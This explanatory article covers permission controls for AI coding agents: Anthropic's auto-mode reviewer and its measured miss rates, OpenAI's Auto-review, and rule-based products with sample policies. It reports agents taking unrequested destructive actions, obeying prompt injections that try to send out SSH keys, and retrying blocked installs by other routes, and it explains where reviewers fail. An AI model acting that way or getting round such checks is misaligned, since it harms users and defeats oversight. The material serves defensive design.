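The reviewer judges an action in up to two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs yes or no as a single token (the unit of text a model produces), with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the filter clears the action, the action runs. If the filter flags it, the same model receives the same prompt with a new final instruction to reason carefully, and the result of this second stage is final. Most actions clear the filter, so the system seldom needs the reasoning stage. When it does, it can reuse most of the computation from the first stage because the prompts are otherwise identical.

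Both prompts tell the model to judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model should assess the script's contents. It should treat a chain of commands as one action. It then checks the action against the block rules, looks for an exception, and considers whether the user authorised the action.

In March there were more than twenty block rules, in four groups:

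- destroying data or sending it out, for example by deleting cloud storage in bulk or force-pushing, which overwrites the history on a shared server
- weakening security, for example by switching off logging or changing the agent's own permissions
- relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as code from an outside repository or a credential it found by searching
- skipping review or affecting other people, for example by deploying to a live service

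The few exceptions covered installing packages the project already lists, pushing to the session's own branch and standard uses of credentials. The current list lets the agent read a project's `.env` file, which often holds keys, and send each key to the service it belongs to. The block list includes printing a live key into the conversation or a file.

Several of these rules depend on what counts as outside. By default, the reviewer trusts the working directory and the remote repositories configured for it when the session starts. It doesn't trust remotes that the agent adds later, so the agent can't get a destination trusted by adding it. Organisations can mark their own repositories, storage and internal services as trusted by describing them in ordinary prose. The reviewer ignores such descriptions in the project's own settings files, because a malicious repository could otherwise include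 its own exemptions.

In the branch case, the deletion matches a rule against irreversible loss and no exception applies, so only the user's request could permit it. Under the prompt, the reviewer must treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised, and "clean up old branches" doesn't specify the ones on the server. The reviewer should therefore block the deletion.

### What the reviewer is not shown

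In the March design, the reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removed all the agent's prose and all tool output.

Anthropic removed the agent's prose because an agent can write persuasive excuses, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. Tool results are the usual route for prompt injection, so removing them keeps most hostile text away from the reviewer. If a file instructs the agent to post the project's keys to an outside address, the reviewer never receives the file, but it receives the attempt to post the keys, which the user didn't request. A separate probe scans tool results and warns the agent when one looks like an attempted hijack.

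The drawback is that the reviewer often can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer's input is the same whether the agent looked the name up correctly or invented it.

Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it worse on a test set of overeager actions, possibly because the agent's framing influenced it. With only the tool calls, the reviewer had the fewest misses but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Including user messages therefore reduces false alarms, but the reviewer can misread them as permission.

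When an agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the first agent asked for looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the instruction before the second agent starts, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison.

### The March 2026 measurements

Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions. One contained 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents. Another contained 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The last contained 1,000 artificial attempts at exfiltration (sending private data out), many of them disguised.

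| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | False negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Like CARE's model referral, the reasoning stage can release actions but can't catch any that the filter missed. The tradeoff looks good here. The stage released about 810 of the roughly 850 actions the filter had wrongly blocked (95%), but it also released about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the exfiltration attempts that the filter had caught.

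According to the precision formula, if 1 in 1,000 actions were dangerous and the system caught overeager actions at the measured rate, about 1% of the filter's blocks would be correct, compared with 17% for both stages together. If 1 in 100 actions were dangerous, the figures would be 10% and 68%.

These calculations treat the measured rates as exact, but the miss rate for overeager actions is based on only 52 cases. Nine misses out of 52 is 17.3%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 52 cases, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but it doesn't explain the figure in its post. The exfiltration result has a much narrower interval, about 4.4% to 7.3%, but Anthropic generated those attacks for the test.

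There are also two reasons to expect more misses on new overeager actions. Somebody noticed all 52 of these cases, and subtler ones that went unnoticed may also be harder for a model to catch. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on these cases and used them to compare different inputs while designing the system, so they aren't an independent test of the finished product.

Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls behind the 0.4% rate included file reads and project edits, which never reach the reviewer. If so, the rate among reviewed actions would be higher. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it determined that the 40 or so blocked calls were harmless, and some of those blocks may have been correct. Employees of an AI company may also use agents differently from other people.

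### Why most misses were errors about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but gave too much weight to something in the conversation that resembled permission. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes offered for review). Cleaning up a PR can involve a force-push, but the user hadn't mentioned one. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as covering later actions too.

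More examples of dangerous commands probably wouldn't fix this, since the reviewer already recognised the commands. The hard part is deciding how much a short, informal instruction permits, and people disagree about that too. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version that improved results overall. A stricter reading of consent would presumably have brought back many of the false alarms that the reasoning stage removes.

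### What happens after a denial

The session continues after an action is denied. Auto mode returns the denial to the agent as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision back to the user. In March, sessions running without a user stopped at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent in such a session now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run.

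False blocks are likely in long sessions. If each harmless reviewed action has a 0.4% chance of being blocked and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in 200 such actions is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%, and the average is 0.8. A design that stopped at every block would therefore interrupt about half of these sessions unnecessarily, whereas in auto mode a false block usually leads only to one retry.

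If false blocks were independent, they would almost never trigger the limits. Three given actions in a row would all be wrongly blocked about once in 16 million times, and an agent would need about 5,000 reviewed actions to reach 20 false blocks. But an agent often retries a legitimate action in slightly different words, so three false blocks in a row are quite plausible. It then makes sense to call in the user, who probably knows something the reviewer doesn't.

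### What has changed since March

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, after tests that included a study with paid testers. It had already changed the reviewer in several ways, and it has since switched the default reviewer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. The reviewer now also receives the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, which holds standing instructions for the agent.

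The reviewer should now block some actions, called hard denies, whatever the user has said. The built-in hard deny covers data exfiltration, and a user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For the other block rules, Anthropic now requires the user's message to describe the exact action, so "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A general "you can force-push" isn't enough because it doesn't name a branch, and an approval normally covers one action. These rules address both consent errors from March, although a model still has to apply them.

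Other changes give the reviewer facts about the target. Before a push or pull request, it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, which Beno's example didn't specify. When Claude Code sends the review request itself, the reviewer doesn't receive command output, so a result showing that a repository is public may not reach it. The reviewer assumes that the repository is private unless other evidence suggests otherwise.

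Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now runs `git status` and gives the reviewer the result. This shows whether the project contains changes that exist nowhere else, which CARE's path scores couldn't show. `git status` normally omits files that Git is set to ignore, which is fine for compiled output but could hide a local settings file with no other copy. The reviewer also blocks a forced delete if its target is a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation. The agent can try again with the actual path written out.

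Anthropic has also loosened some rules. In March, the block list included pushing directly to a project's main branch. The current defaults allow it if the content passes the other checks.

Anthropic offers some evidence that the added facts help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it information about the repository's visibility and state and about data handling. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic hadn't received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The post gives no new false positive rate and no new result for the 52 overeager actions, so the March figures may not describe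 the current product.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI built a similar reviewer into Codex. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent works inside a sandbox, and the reviewer considers an action only when the agent asks to go outside it, typically to use the network or change a file outside the permitted folders. The agent could therefore delete a folder of uncommitted source code inside the project without a review, whereas Claude Code's auto mode would normally review that shell command.

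The reviewer's input also differs. Auto-review receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can make its own read-only checks. It can therefore trace where a job name came from, which Anthropic's reviewer can't. But the agent's own account of events or hostile text in tool results could mislead it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers misled it into approving some commands.

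According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Auto-review lets low- and medium-risk actions go ahead if the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user. The reviewer denies critical-risk actions outright, much as Anthropic's hard denies do. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

After a denial, the agent receives the reasons and an instruction to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the action again and may still deny it.

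Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but they went to Auto-review instead, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found another way, and after the other three it stopped to ask.

The seven denials are 1% of reviewed actions, or 0.07% of all actions. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is the closest figure to a false positive rate, but users may have approved some harmful actions.

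On artificial cases, OpenAI's Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks by prompt injection. The second figure covers running an attacker's code, leaking secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to cases that weren't serious enough to block. Anthropic's reviewer caught 83% of overeager actions in March, but those cases were real. It did much better on artificial exfiltration than on real overeager actions, so the difference between 90.3% and 83% could come entirely from the test sets.

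Anthropic commissioned the only direct comparison of the two products from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 prompt-injection attempts per model using attacks developed against an older Claude model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without permission checks, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol without checks was 19.03%, but that test used full access, which also turns off the sandbox, so the sandbox may account for part of the fall to 5.83%. The comparison mostly shows how well the agents themselves resist injection, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

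### Fixed rules or a model

Some developers reject model reviewers for this job. Authensor's *How We Built SafeClaw's Action Classifier* (2026) explains why SafeClaw, the company's own product, uses only fixed rules. A developer who writes a policy that denies every write outside one folder needs to be certain that the software will apply it, and a model's verdict is always somewhat probabilistic. SafeClaw puts each action into a standard form, assigns it to a category and applies the first matching policy rule. This typically takes less than a millisecond. When the rules don't settle the matter, SafeClaw holds the action for a person to review.

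Fixed rules are also easier to audit. An administrator can read the rule that blocked an action, run the same action again and get the same answer. A model reviewer can supply reasons, and Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews, but the same action may get a different verdict next time. Changing the model can alter verdicts even if the policy stays the same. Arguments from a person or a hostile file can also change a model's verdict, which is impossible with a pattern match.

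Predictable software can still be wrong. CARE's rules alone missed about a quarter of the dangerous commands in its main test, and they would miss the same ones on every run. But because the rules are fixed, an administrator can find such a failure by testing and expect the repair to last.

The stronger reply is that fixed rules can't determine what the user authorised. A rule about deleting branches on the server has to allow the deletion, forbid it or ask, and the result is the same whether the user requested exactly this deletion or something vaguer. An administrator could add conditions on a branch's name or creator, which would help but wouldn't settle what "clean up old branches" meant. SafeClaw asks a person, which works well if the person reads the question carefully and isn't asked too often. Trębacz and colleagues describe their choice as one that "sacrifices determinism for expressivity",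 meaning that the policy can refer to the user's intentions but its enforcement is less certain.

Both companies combine a model reviewer with other controls. Codex uses a sandbox, and Claude Code applies fixed deny rules before the reviewer receives anything. Whether a model or one of these controls is the better tool depends on whether the user's permission should matter. If no one in an organisation may upload customer records from a laptop, a fixed rule or a sandbox is better wherever it can identify the upload, because the conversation is irrelevant. Deleting a branch, however, is acceptable when the user wants it, so a check that ignores the user's request will either block wanted deletions or allow unwanted ones.

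Even a clear instruction is less reliable in a conversation than in a rule. If a user tells Claude Code not to push, the reviewer should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But the reviewer rereads the conversation for restrictions before each verdict, and the user's message may be lost when the harness shortens a long session to save space. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

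## How default-deny endpoint rules are written: published rule sets

A deny rule is more dependable than an instruction in a conversation, but its author has to decide in advance what it covers. Several companies and open-source projects publish the rules they supply for agents, or explain how to write them. These rules and guides show what a product should do with a given request, but not how many dangerous actions it stops or how many harmless ones it blocks. Even reports from real use can omit these figures. *VIGIL* (Ahuja, Kordjazi et al., 2026) describes a ten-week pilot of an IT-support agent on 100 Amazon computers, in which a policy engine let the agent's low-risk commands run, asked the user about moderate-risk ones and blocked the rest. The paper reports how fast the agent diagnosed faults and how much users trusted it, but not how often the engine blocked a command or whether those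 blocks were correct.

### The parts of a rule

Endor Labs, a software security company, gives an example rule for `rm`, the Unix command that deletes files. The rule lets an agent run `rm` 20 times in a session and blocks every later attempt. Like most rules for agents, it has six parts.

| Part | In this rule | Alternatives in other published rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Any agent session | Certain users, or everyone except exempt users |
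| Action | Running a shell command | Reading, writing or deleting a file; contacting a website |
| Target | Commands that begin with `rm` | A file path, a web address, a chat channel |
| Condition | The session has already had 20 such commands | The sandbox is off; it is outside working hours |
| Outcome | Block | Allow, ask, log only |
| Message | Which call this was, and what the limit is | A reason, or an approved alternative |

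This rule uses the number of deletions as a rough substitute for context, because a few deletions are routine but a long run may mean something has gone wrong. However, it counts commands rather than files, so one recursive deletion of a whole project uses up only one of the 20.

It is hard to establish who is acting, because an agent's command runs under the user's identity. A hook avoids this problem because only the harness calls it, but software outside the harness has to work out which programs are agents. Keeper's *Agentic AI Access Policy* describes a product that recognises known agents by their signatures and scores other programs on how likely they are to be agents. Its sample policy covers only programs that score at least 90%, so it would miss an unfamiliar agent that scores 80% and could mistakenly cover a person's own script.

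### What happens when no rule matches

In May 2026, the developers of Falco, an open-source security monitor, introduced Prempti, an experimental project that applies Falco's rules to agents' tool calls. According to Falco's *Guardrails and Observability for AI Coding Agents*, Prempti enforces its deny and ask rules and allows everything else. That makes it a denylist with a permissive default. SafeClaw, by contrast, publishes a default-deny policy for developers' workstations.

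The default matters most when a rule has a gap. SafeClaw's policy denies reads of files named `.env`. Its sample log lists this rule as the reason an agent was refused access to `.env.production`, but the rule's pattern matches only the exact name `.env`. The policy's default should still block the read, because no allow rule covers the file. Endor Labs suggests a similar pattern as an example for a blocklist, and it matches only paths that end in `.env`. If the blocklist had no other rule, an agent could read the production keys.

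Airlock Digital's *Taking Control of Agentic AI Workers with a Prevention First Approach* shows the difference between a blocklist and a default-deny policy with a live agent. The company, which sells software that lets only approved programs run, told Codex to install a PDF reader on a protected computer. A blocklist rule stopped the usual installation tool, but the agent then downloaded the program another way and tried several times to start it. The default-deny policy blocked each attempt because nobody had approved the program. The downloads succeeded because a default-deny policy blocks only the kinds of actions it covers, and this one covered running programs, not fetching files. The demonstration was a single session that the vendor chose to publish, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how reliably it works.

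Airlock Digital's other demonstration shows a drawback of default-deny. The agent had to connect to a server that the user already had a key for. The connection program was blocked only because no rule allowed it, and the agent eventually gave the user the commands to run by hand. If the user had a good reason to connect, this was a false positive, and it would recur until an administrator added a rule allowing the program. CARE's near-default-deny setting had the same problem on a larger scale.

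### A short policy and five requests

The following policy covers the actions that cause the most concern on a developer's computer. WORKSPACE stands for the project's folder, and two asterisks (`**`) mean everything below a folder.

```
applies to: AI agents on developers' laptops
if no rule matches: DENY

1. DENY   read, write, delete     ~/.aws/**, ~/.ssh/**,
                                  any file named .env or .env.*
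          message: "Credential file. Ask the user to do this step."

2. ALLOW  delete whole folder     WORKSPACE/build

3. DENY   delete whole folder     anywhere
          message: "Delete single files, or ask the user."

4. ALLOW  read, write,            WORKSPACE/**
          delete single file

5. ASK    git push                to origin, not to main, not forced

6. ALLOW  network request         packages.example.com
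```

The checker must resolve each path to its real absolute path before comparing it with a rule. Otherwise a symbolic link inside the project could make a file elsewhere on the disk look like part of WORKSPACE. A usable policy would also need rules allowing the project's build and test commands, since this one refuses them all.

Published systems differ in what they do when several rules match. SafeClaw reads its rules from top to bottom and applies the first match, as does the open-source tool described in agentsh's *Policy Reference*. In Prempti, according to Falco's guide for rule authors, deny overrides ask and ask overrides allow, regardless of rule order. Adaptive's *Governance & observability* describes the same principle for a product that can apply several policies to one agent. The two methods give the same result for four of these five requests.

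| Request | First match wins | Deny overrides allow |
|---|---|---|
| Write `WORKSPACE/src/login.py` | Allow (rule 4) | Allow (rule 4) |
| Read `~/.aws/credentials` | Deny (rule 1) | Deny (rule 1) |
| Delete the folder `WORKSPACE/build` | Allow (rule 2) | Deny (rule 3) |
| Push the branch `fix-login` to origin | Ask (rule 5) | Ask (rule 5) |
| Send a file to `files.example.net` | Deny (no rule matches) | Deny (no rule matches) |

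The build folder matches both rule 2 and rule 3. If the first match wins, rule 2 works as an exception to rule 3. If deny overrides allow, rule 2 has no effect, because rule 3 denies every deletion that rule 2 would permit. The author would then have to write the exception into rule 3, as "anywhere except WORKSPACE/build". Falco's guide recommends this method for Prempti and gives an example that adds "and not" and a folder name to an existing deny rule.

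Order causes the opposite problem under first match. If someone moved rule 4 to the top, the agent could read a `.env` file inside the project, because the general permission for WORKSPACE would apply before the credential rule. SafeClaw's workstation policy also depends on order. It denies writes to any path that starts at the root of the disk, then allows writes to the project's source folder. This works for the relative paths in its sample log. If the checker first expanded every path to its full form, the deny rule would block ordinary edits to the project's own files.

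Deny-overrides is probably the safer choice where many people contribute rules, because nobody can cancel a prohibition by adding a permission. First match makes exceptions easier to write, but a reviewer has to check every new rule against all the rules below it.

A single request can also have several targets. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system for the agent framework OpenClaw that separately checks the command, file paths and network addresses in each tool call. It denies the call if any of them is on a denylist, allows it if all of them are on an allowlist, and otherwise asks the user. Under this scheme, the push to origin would need a network rule for origin's address as well as rule 5. SafeClaw instead gives each request one label. Its workstation policy limits network requests to one package registry but allows every Git command, so a push can send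 code to another address under the Git rule. That rule also permits forced pushes, which Anthropic's reviewer blocks unless the user has asked for them.

### Where six products act and what they do by default

Version 7.1 of Airlock Digital's software added Agentic Control, a feature that covers agents' individual actions. Two larger security companies also have agent controls. Microsoft has a preview feature in Defender for Endpoint, its security software for company computers. Palo Alto Networks has Koi, a product it acquired and describes in *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* (2026).

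| Product | Where it acts | Default behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Prempti | A hook before each tool call in Claude Code | Enforces the supplied deny and ask rules; other actions run |
| Endor Labs | Hooks in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Snowflake Cortex Code | Enforces nearly all of its 50-plus supplied policies; other actions run |
| ClawGuard | Between OpenClaw and its tools | Asks about unlisted actions and refuses them if nobody answers |
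| Agentic Control | On the endpoint, before actions by supported agents such as Codex and Claude | Refuses unapproved programs; no stated default for an agent's unlisted commands |
| Microsoft Defender | Hooks in supported agents; network traffic for some others | Off until an administrator turns it on |
| Koi | Cursor, Claude Code and Antigravity, among others | Blocks or asks when an administrator's rule matches; no stated default for the rest |

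Only ClawGuard clearly withholds permission from every unlisted tool call, and it asks before it refuses.

**Prempti.** Grasso's *Introducing Prempti* lists supplied rules that deny reads and writes of SSH keys, cloud credentials and `.env` files. The rules also cover destructive commands and attempts to switch off the agent's sandbox. File access outside the project directory can trigger a question to the user. Another rule denies reads and writes under `/etc/`. Taken literally, it would block harmless reads of `/etc/os-release`, which CARE allows.

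**Endor Labs** supplies policies that block secret access and destructive commands, and apply an "ask" rule to riskier routine actions such as installing packages. The company explains that the effect of "ask" depends on the agent, because each harness gives hooks different powers.

| Agent | What an "ask" rule does to a tool call |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Pauses for the user's approval |
| Cursor | Pauses for shell commands and calls to outside tools, but denies file reads |
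| Codex | Lets the call proceed, shows the user the message and gives the model an instruction to confirm |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Prompts the user in agent mode |
| GitHub Copilot's command-line tool | Lets the call proceed and records it |
| Snowflake Cortex Code | Shows the agent's own prompt, without the policy's reason |

An "ask before force-pushing" rule that an administrator writes and tests in Claude Code would not make Codex pause, unless Codex's own approval prompt appears. There is a similar problem with TanStack, a software library that translates one policy into the settings of several harnesses, because it skips any rule a harness can't express and gives a warning. On Codex and xAI's Grok Build, a plain denylist with a permissive default has no effect, which leaves the sandbox as the remaining barrier.

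Endor Labs also offers a model reviewer, which is off by default. Administrators mark each command rule as "risk" (the default), which the model may overrule, or "governance", which it may not. When the reviewer is on for all commands or for those that match a rule, the model can release a command outside an allowlist marked "risk", so an administrator who wants default-deny has to change the mark to "governance".

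**ClawGuard** is designed to base fixed rules on the user's request. Before the agent uses any tool, a language model turns that request into a list of permitted addresses, folders and commands, and the user confirms or edits the list. The model hasn't yet read any outside content, so a hostile web page can't influence the rules. After that, fixed matching against the list determines whether an action is allowed.

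In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize three blog posts and save the summary in a reports folder. The confirmed rules allow web requests to the blog, reading, and writing in that folder, and they deny all shell commands. One post contains an instruction to send the user's SSH key to an outside server. The agent obeys and issues a shell command, which ClawGuard blocks because the task's rules deny the shell and a permanent base rule denies the key file. The agent then writes the summary without interruption. The base rules take precedence, so access to the SSH folder would be denied even if the user had confirmed it.

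The method suits a task with a clear scope. If a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", the model would still have to guess which branches to permit, though the user would see the guess before the work began. For open-ended programming, the list would have to be long or the agent would have to ask for approval often. In their attack tests, Zhao and colleagues automatically refused every approval request, so the results describe a stricter system than one in which a user sometimes approves them.

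Airlock Digital's *Agentic Control* describes separate rules for people and agents on the same computer. A company could let an employee delete folders in a terminal but deny the same command to the employee's agent. It is less clear whether agents' commands are denied by default. Administrators "choose permitted commands", which suggests an allowlist, but a screenshot's caption refers to "block rules for AI agent commands". This default matters for approved programs like Git, because program-level control can only allow or refuse Git as a whole, and the agent rules have to distinguish a harmless status check from a forced push.

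Microsoft Defender scans the user's prompt, the agent's tool calls and the tools' responses for prompt injection, but Microsoft doesn't describe a way for administrators to write their own rules about actions. Defender might stop an agent from following a web page's hidden instruction to upload `.env`, but it probably wouldn't stop an overeager action like the token search in Anthropic's log. Koi lets administrators write their own rules for shell commands, files, outside tools and network requests, with "block" and "ask" as the two outcomes.

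### Keeping the policy out of the agent's reach

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that a malicious pull request or the agent can change the instruction files that guide coding agents. A policy stored in the project folder could be changed the same way, since the agent can normally edit that folder.

Prempti runs under the user's own account, so it protects its files with further rules. One denies the agent any write to Prempti's folder, and another denies every use of Prempti's control program. An agent can draft a new rule, but the user has to install it by stopping Prempti, copying the file and starting Prempti again. Tool calls run unchecked while Prempti is stopped. The user can still edit or remove any rule.

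Stronger protection requires settings that the user's account can't change. Microsoft guards the Defender setting with tamper protection. In *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, pisinger found the hook's configuration among Windows' machine-wide policies. Claude Code's managed settings protect deny rules in the same way.

Endor Labs manages policy centrally, but its hooks download the policy when a session starts, so an urgent new rule has no effect on an agent that is already running. A team can also replace a company-wide policy by saving another under the same name in its own part of the system, so permission to edit a team's settings can include permission to weaken the company's. In *Agentic AI Control & Governance* (2026), Airlock Digital promises version-controlled changes and limits on who may manage policy. Both would help an administrator find out who loosened a rule and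 when.

### Logging before blocking

Most of these products have a log-only mode, and Keeper's policies start in it. Prempti starts with blocking on, though Grasso recommends running it in monitor mode for a few sessions first. Endor Labs has a switch that turns every block into an alert. Microsoft recommends starting with a few devices in audit mode, reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks, extending audit mode to more devices, and only then beginning to block.

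A log-only period is particularly useful for a default-deny policy because the log records everything the policy would have refused, which gives the administrator a list of candidates for new allow rules. With a denylist, the log includes only the actions its author anticipated.

A log with no false alarms is stronger evidence the more actions it covers. If a rule raises no false alarms in *N* harmless actions, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*N* at 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 actions and 0.1% for 3,000. Two weeks of logs from a few laptops may be enough to test a rule about shell commands, which agents run constantly, but not one about deployments. The log also has no record of how an agent would react to a refusal, because log-only mode lets every action go ahead.

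### Exceptions with an owner and an end date

Suppose the release team's agents need one of the credentials that rule 1 protects. Exempting the whole team from rule 1 would also expose their SSH keys. A narrower exception covers one file, one kind of access and a limited time:

```
exception to rule 1
ALLOW    read   ~/.aws/test-deploy
for:     agents of the release team
owner:   head of the release team
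expires: 31 January 2027
```

This exception belongs above rule 1 in a first-match system, but must go inside rule 1 in a deny-overrides system. The owner can say whether the team still needs the exception. If nobody remembers to ask, it lapses on the date given.

Published products only partly support exceptions that are limited in scope and time. Endor Labs lets administrators exempt users from a policy by name, but it describes no expiry date for exemptions, and an exempt user skips the whole policy. Its rules can also be limited to particular users, which narrows their scope but doesn't set an end date. Keeper's policies can include date and time conditions, so an administrator could create an exception that expires automatically. Koi lets developers request exclusions through the agent's interface. This is convenient, but someone still has to judge each request, and quick approvals with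 no end date gradually make a default-deny policy permissive.

### Testing the rules

Prempti's sample rule against piping text into a shell shows why rules need tests. One of the patterns it looks for is a pipe followed by "sh". A command that pipes a file into `sha256sum`, a harmless program that computes a checksum, matches this pattern, so the rule would block it and report an attempt to pipe into a shell interpreter. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, published a longer version of the rule that covers more ways of writing the dangerous command but produces the same false alarm.

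Falco's validation tool would accept both versions, because it checks whether a rule has correct syntax and refers to real fields. It can't check whether the rule matches what its author intended. Even the guide for rule authors wrongly says that a search for "rm" would also match `mkdir` and `chmod`, neither of which contains that string.

The remedy is to test the rules as programmers test code, against examples with known answers. For rule 1, an administrator might list `.env`, `.env.production` and `~/.aws/credentials` as requests to deny, and the source file `environment.py` as one to allow. Running these tests after every change would have exposed the gap in SafeClaw's `.env` rule if they had also checked which rule produced the refusal. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the cloud company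 KloudStax, recommends turning known dangers, such as an agent reading its own credentials, into automated tests that run whenever someone adds a tool. Human testers can then look for problems the tests don't cover.

### When the checker fails

The checker that enforces a policy can crash, time out or lose its connection. It "fails open" if the action then runs and "fails closed" if the action is stopped. This choice is separate from the policy's default, so even a strict default-deny policy gives no protection while a checker that fails open is down.

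Endor Labs' hook fails open, according to the company's reference page. The hook has five seconds to check each event, or ten when the model reviewer is on. If it hasn't finished by then, it allows the action so that an outage can't stall the agent. It also allows the action if it can't reach the company's service to check a package for malware. The ordinary pattern rules don't need a connection, because the hook keeps a copy on the computer. If that copy becomes unreadable, the hook uses the built-in policies instead.

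SafeClaw's *Deny-by-Default Architecture Explained* argues for failing closed because a company can recover from downtime but not from a data breach. It adds that a blocked agent alerts someone to the fault, whereas a checker that fails open may go unnoticed. Awesome Copilot's *Agent Safety*, a set of guidelines for developers, also advises denying an action when a check returns an error. Endor Labs' documentation describes a failure that could go unnoticed. If the company's hook can't run, the event is missing from the log of violations, so an administrator who relied on that log would find nothing wrong.

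On the other hand, a faulty update to a checker that fails closed could stop every agent in a company at once, and frustrated users might then remove it. A reasonable compromise is to fail closed for the few actions that could do lasting harm and fail open for the rest, with a separate alarm when a computer stops reporting. This only works if something simple and local, such as the harness's own deny rules, can still recognise those actions when the main checker is down. For Defender, pisinger found a 12-second limit on the hooks in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, but Microsoft's overview doesn't specify what happens to an action when a scan takes longer.

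### Why some products explain a denial

A person whose action is blocked can ask a colleague what to do, but an agent usually tries something else. David Cottingham, Airlock Digital's chief product officer, argues in Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* that agents keep looking for alternatives, however risky, so a bare refusal can make matters worse. In the company's installation demonstration, for example, the agent responded to each block with another attempt. Agentic Control therefore reports its decision to the agent, and administrators can add an explanation or an approved alternative.

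The most useful messages give the agent an alternative. Anthropic's example hook for software releases allows releases to a development system and sometimes asks before a release to a test system. For the live system, its message tells the agent to open a change ticket, wait for the release manager's approval and then call the tool again with the ticket. An agent that follows these steps has no reason to look for another way to release the software.

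Other products use messages mainly to discourage the agent from trying again. Endor Labs' denial message names the violation category, quotes the text that triggered the rule and tells the agent not to work around the block. Falco advises rule authors to address denial messages to the language model, which passes them on to the user, and to address questions to the person who must answer them.

Airlock Digital claims that its denial messages get the agent to the right outcome on the first retry, but it has published no measurements. The claim is plausible for an agent that is mistaken or overeager, because it is trying to help and lacks only the information. It is less plausible for a hijacked agent, which may try to get around the block and could even use a detailed reason to rephrase its request. The rule therefore still has to block the action when the agent ignores the message.

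### Hard denies as a first step

The simplest policy is a short list of things an agent may never do. Thakker considers this a reasonable start for a new team but not enough for an agent with a terminal, because "a coding agent will always find the command you didn't think to forbid". His ten-line alternative is an allowlist. The agent works on one project in a disposable environment, where it may edit files, run approved build, test and formatting tools, and use read-only Git commands. It must ask before running any other command. It can reach only listed network addresses, a person must approve any new software dependency, and the session ends when it reaches a spending or time limit.

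This is stricter than what Prempti and Endor Labs supply, and it would take more work to maintain because every project has its own tools. Each missing entry interrupts someone. Endor Labs recommends allowlists for small, known sets, such as approved outside tools or access to production credentials, and blocklists for destructive commands. That seems sensible, since an administrator can list the three servers an agent may contact but would struggle to list every harmless shell command. However, it leaves the shell as the weak point, which is where Thakker expects the unlisted command to appear.

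He would also move several rules out of the command policy. The version-control server can reject direct pushes to the main branch, a firewall can limit network access, and the identity system can control which credentials the agent gets. Rule 5 in the example policy works only if the checker correctly identifies a command as a push and parses its destination. A protected branch on the server rejects the same push from any program, including a script the checker never examined.

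## Controlled trials of allowlists and denylists in coding agents

Many protections in coding harnesses are inactive until the user turns them on. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 40 harnesses for ten security mechanisms, including command allowlists, command denylists and file path limits. Three language models and two researchers independently rated all 400 combinations of harness and mechanism from source code and official documentation. They confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 cases and absent in 83, but couldn't determine whether it was present in the other 112, most of which involved closed-source products. Of the 205 confirmed mechanisms, 109 are off by default.

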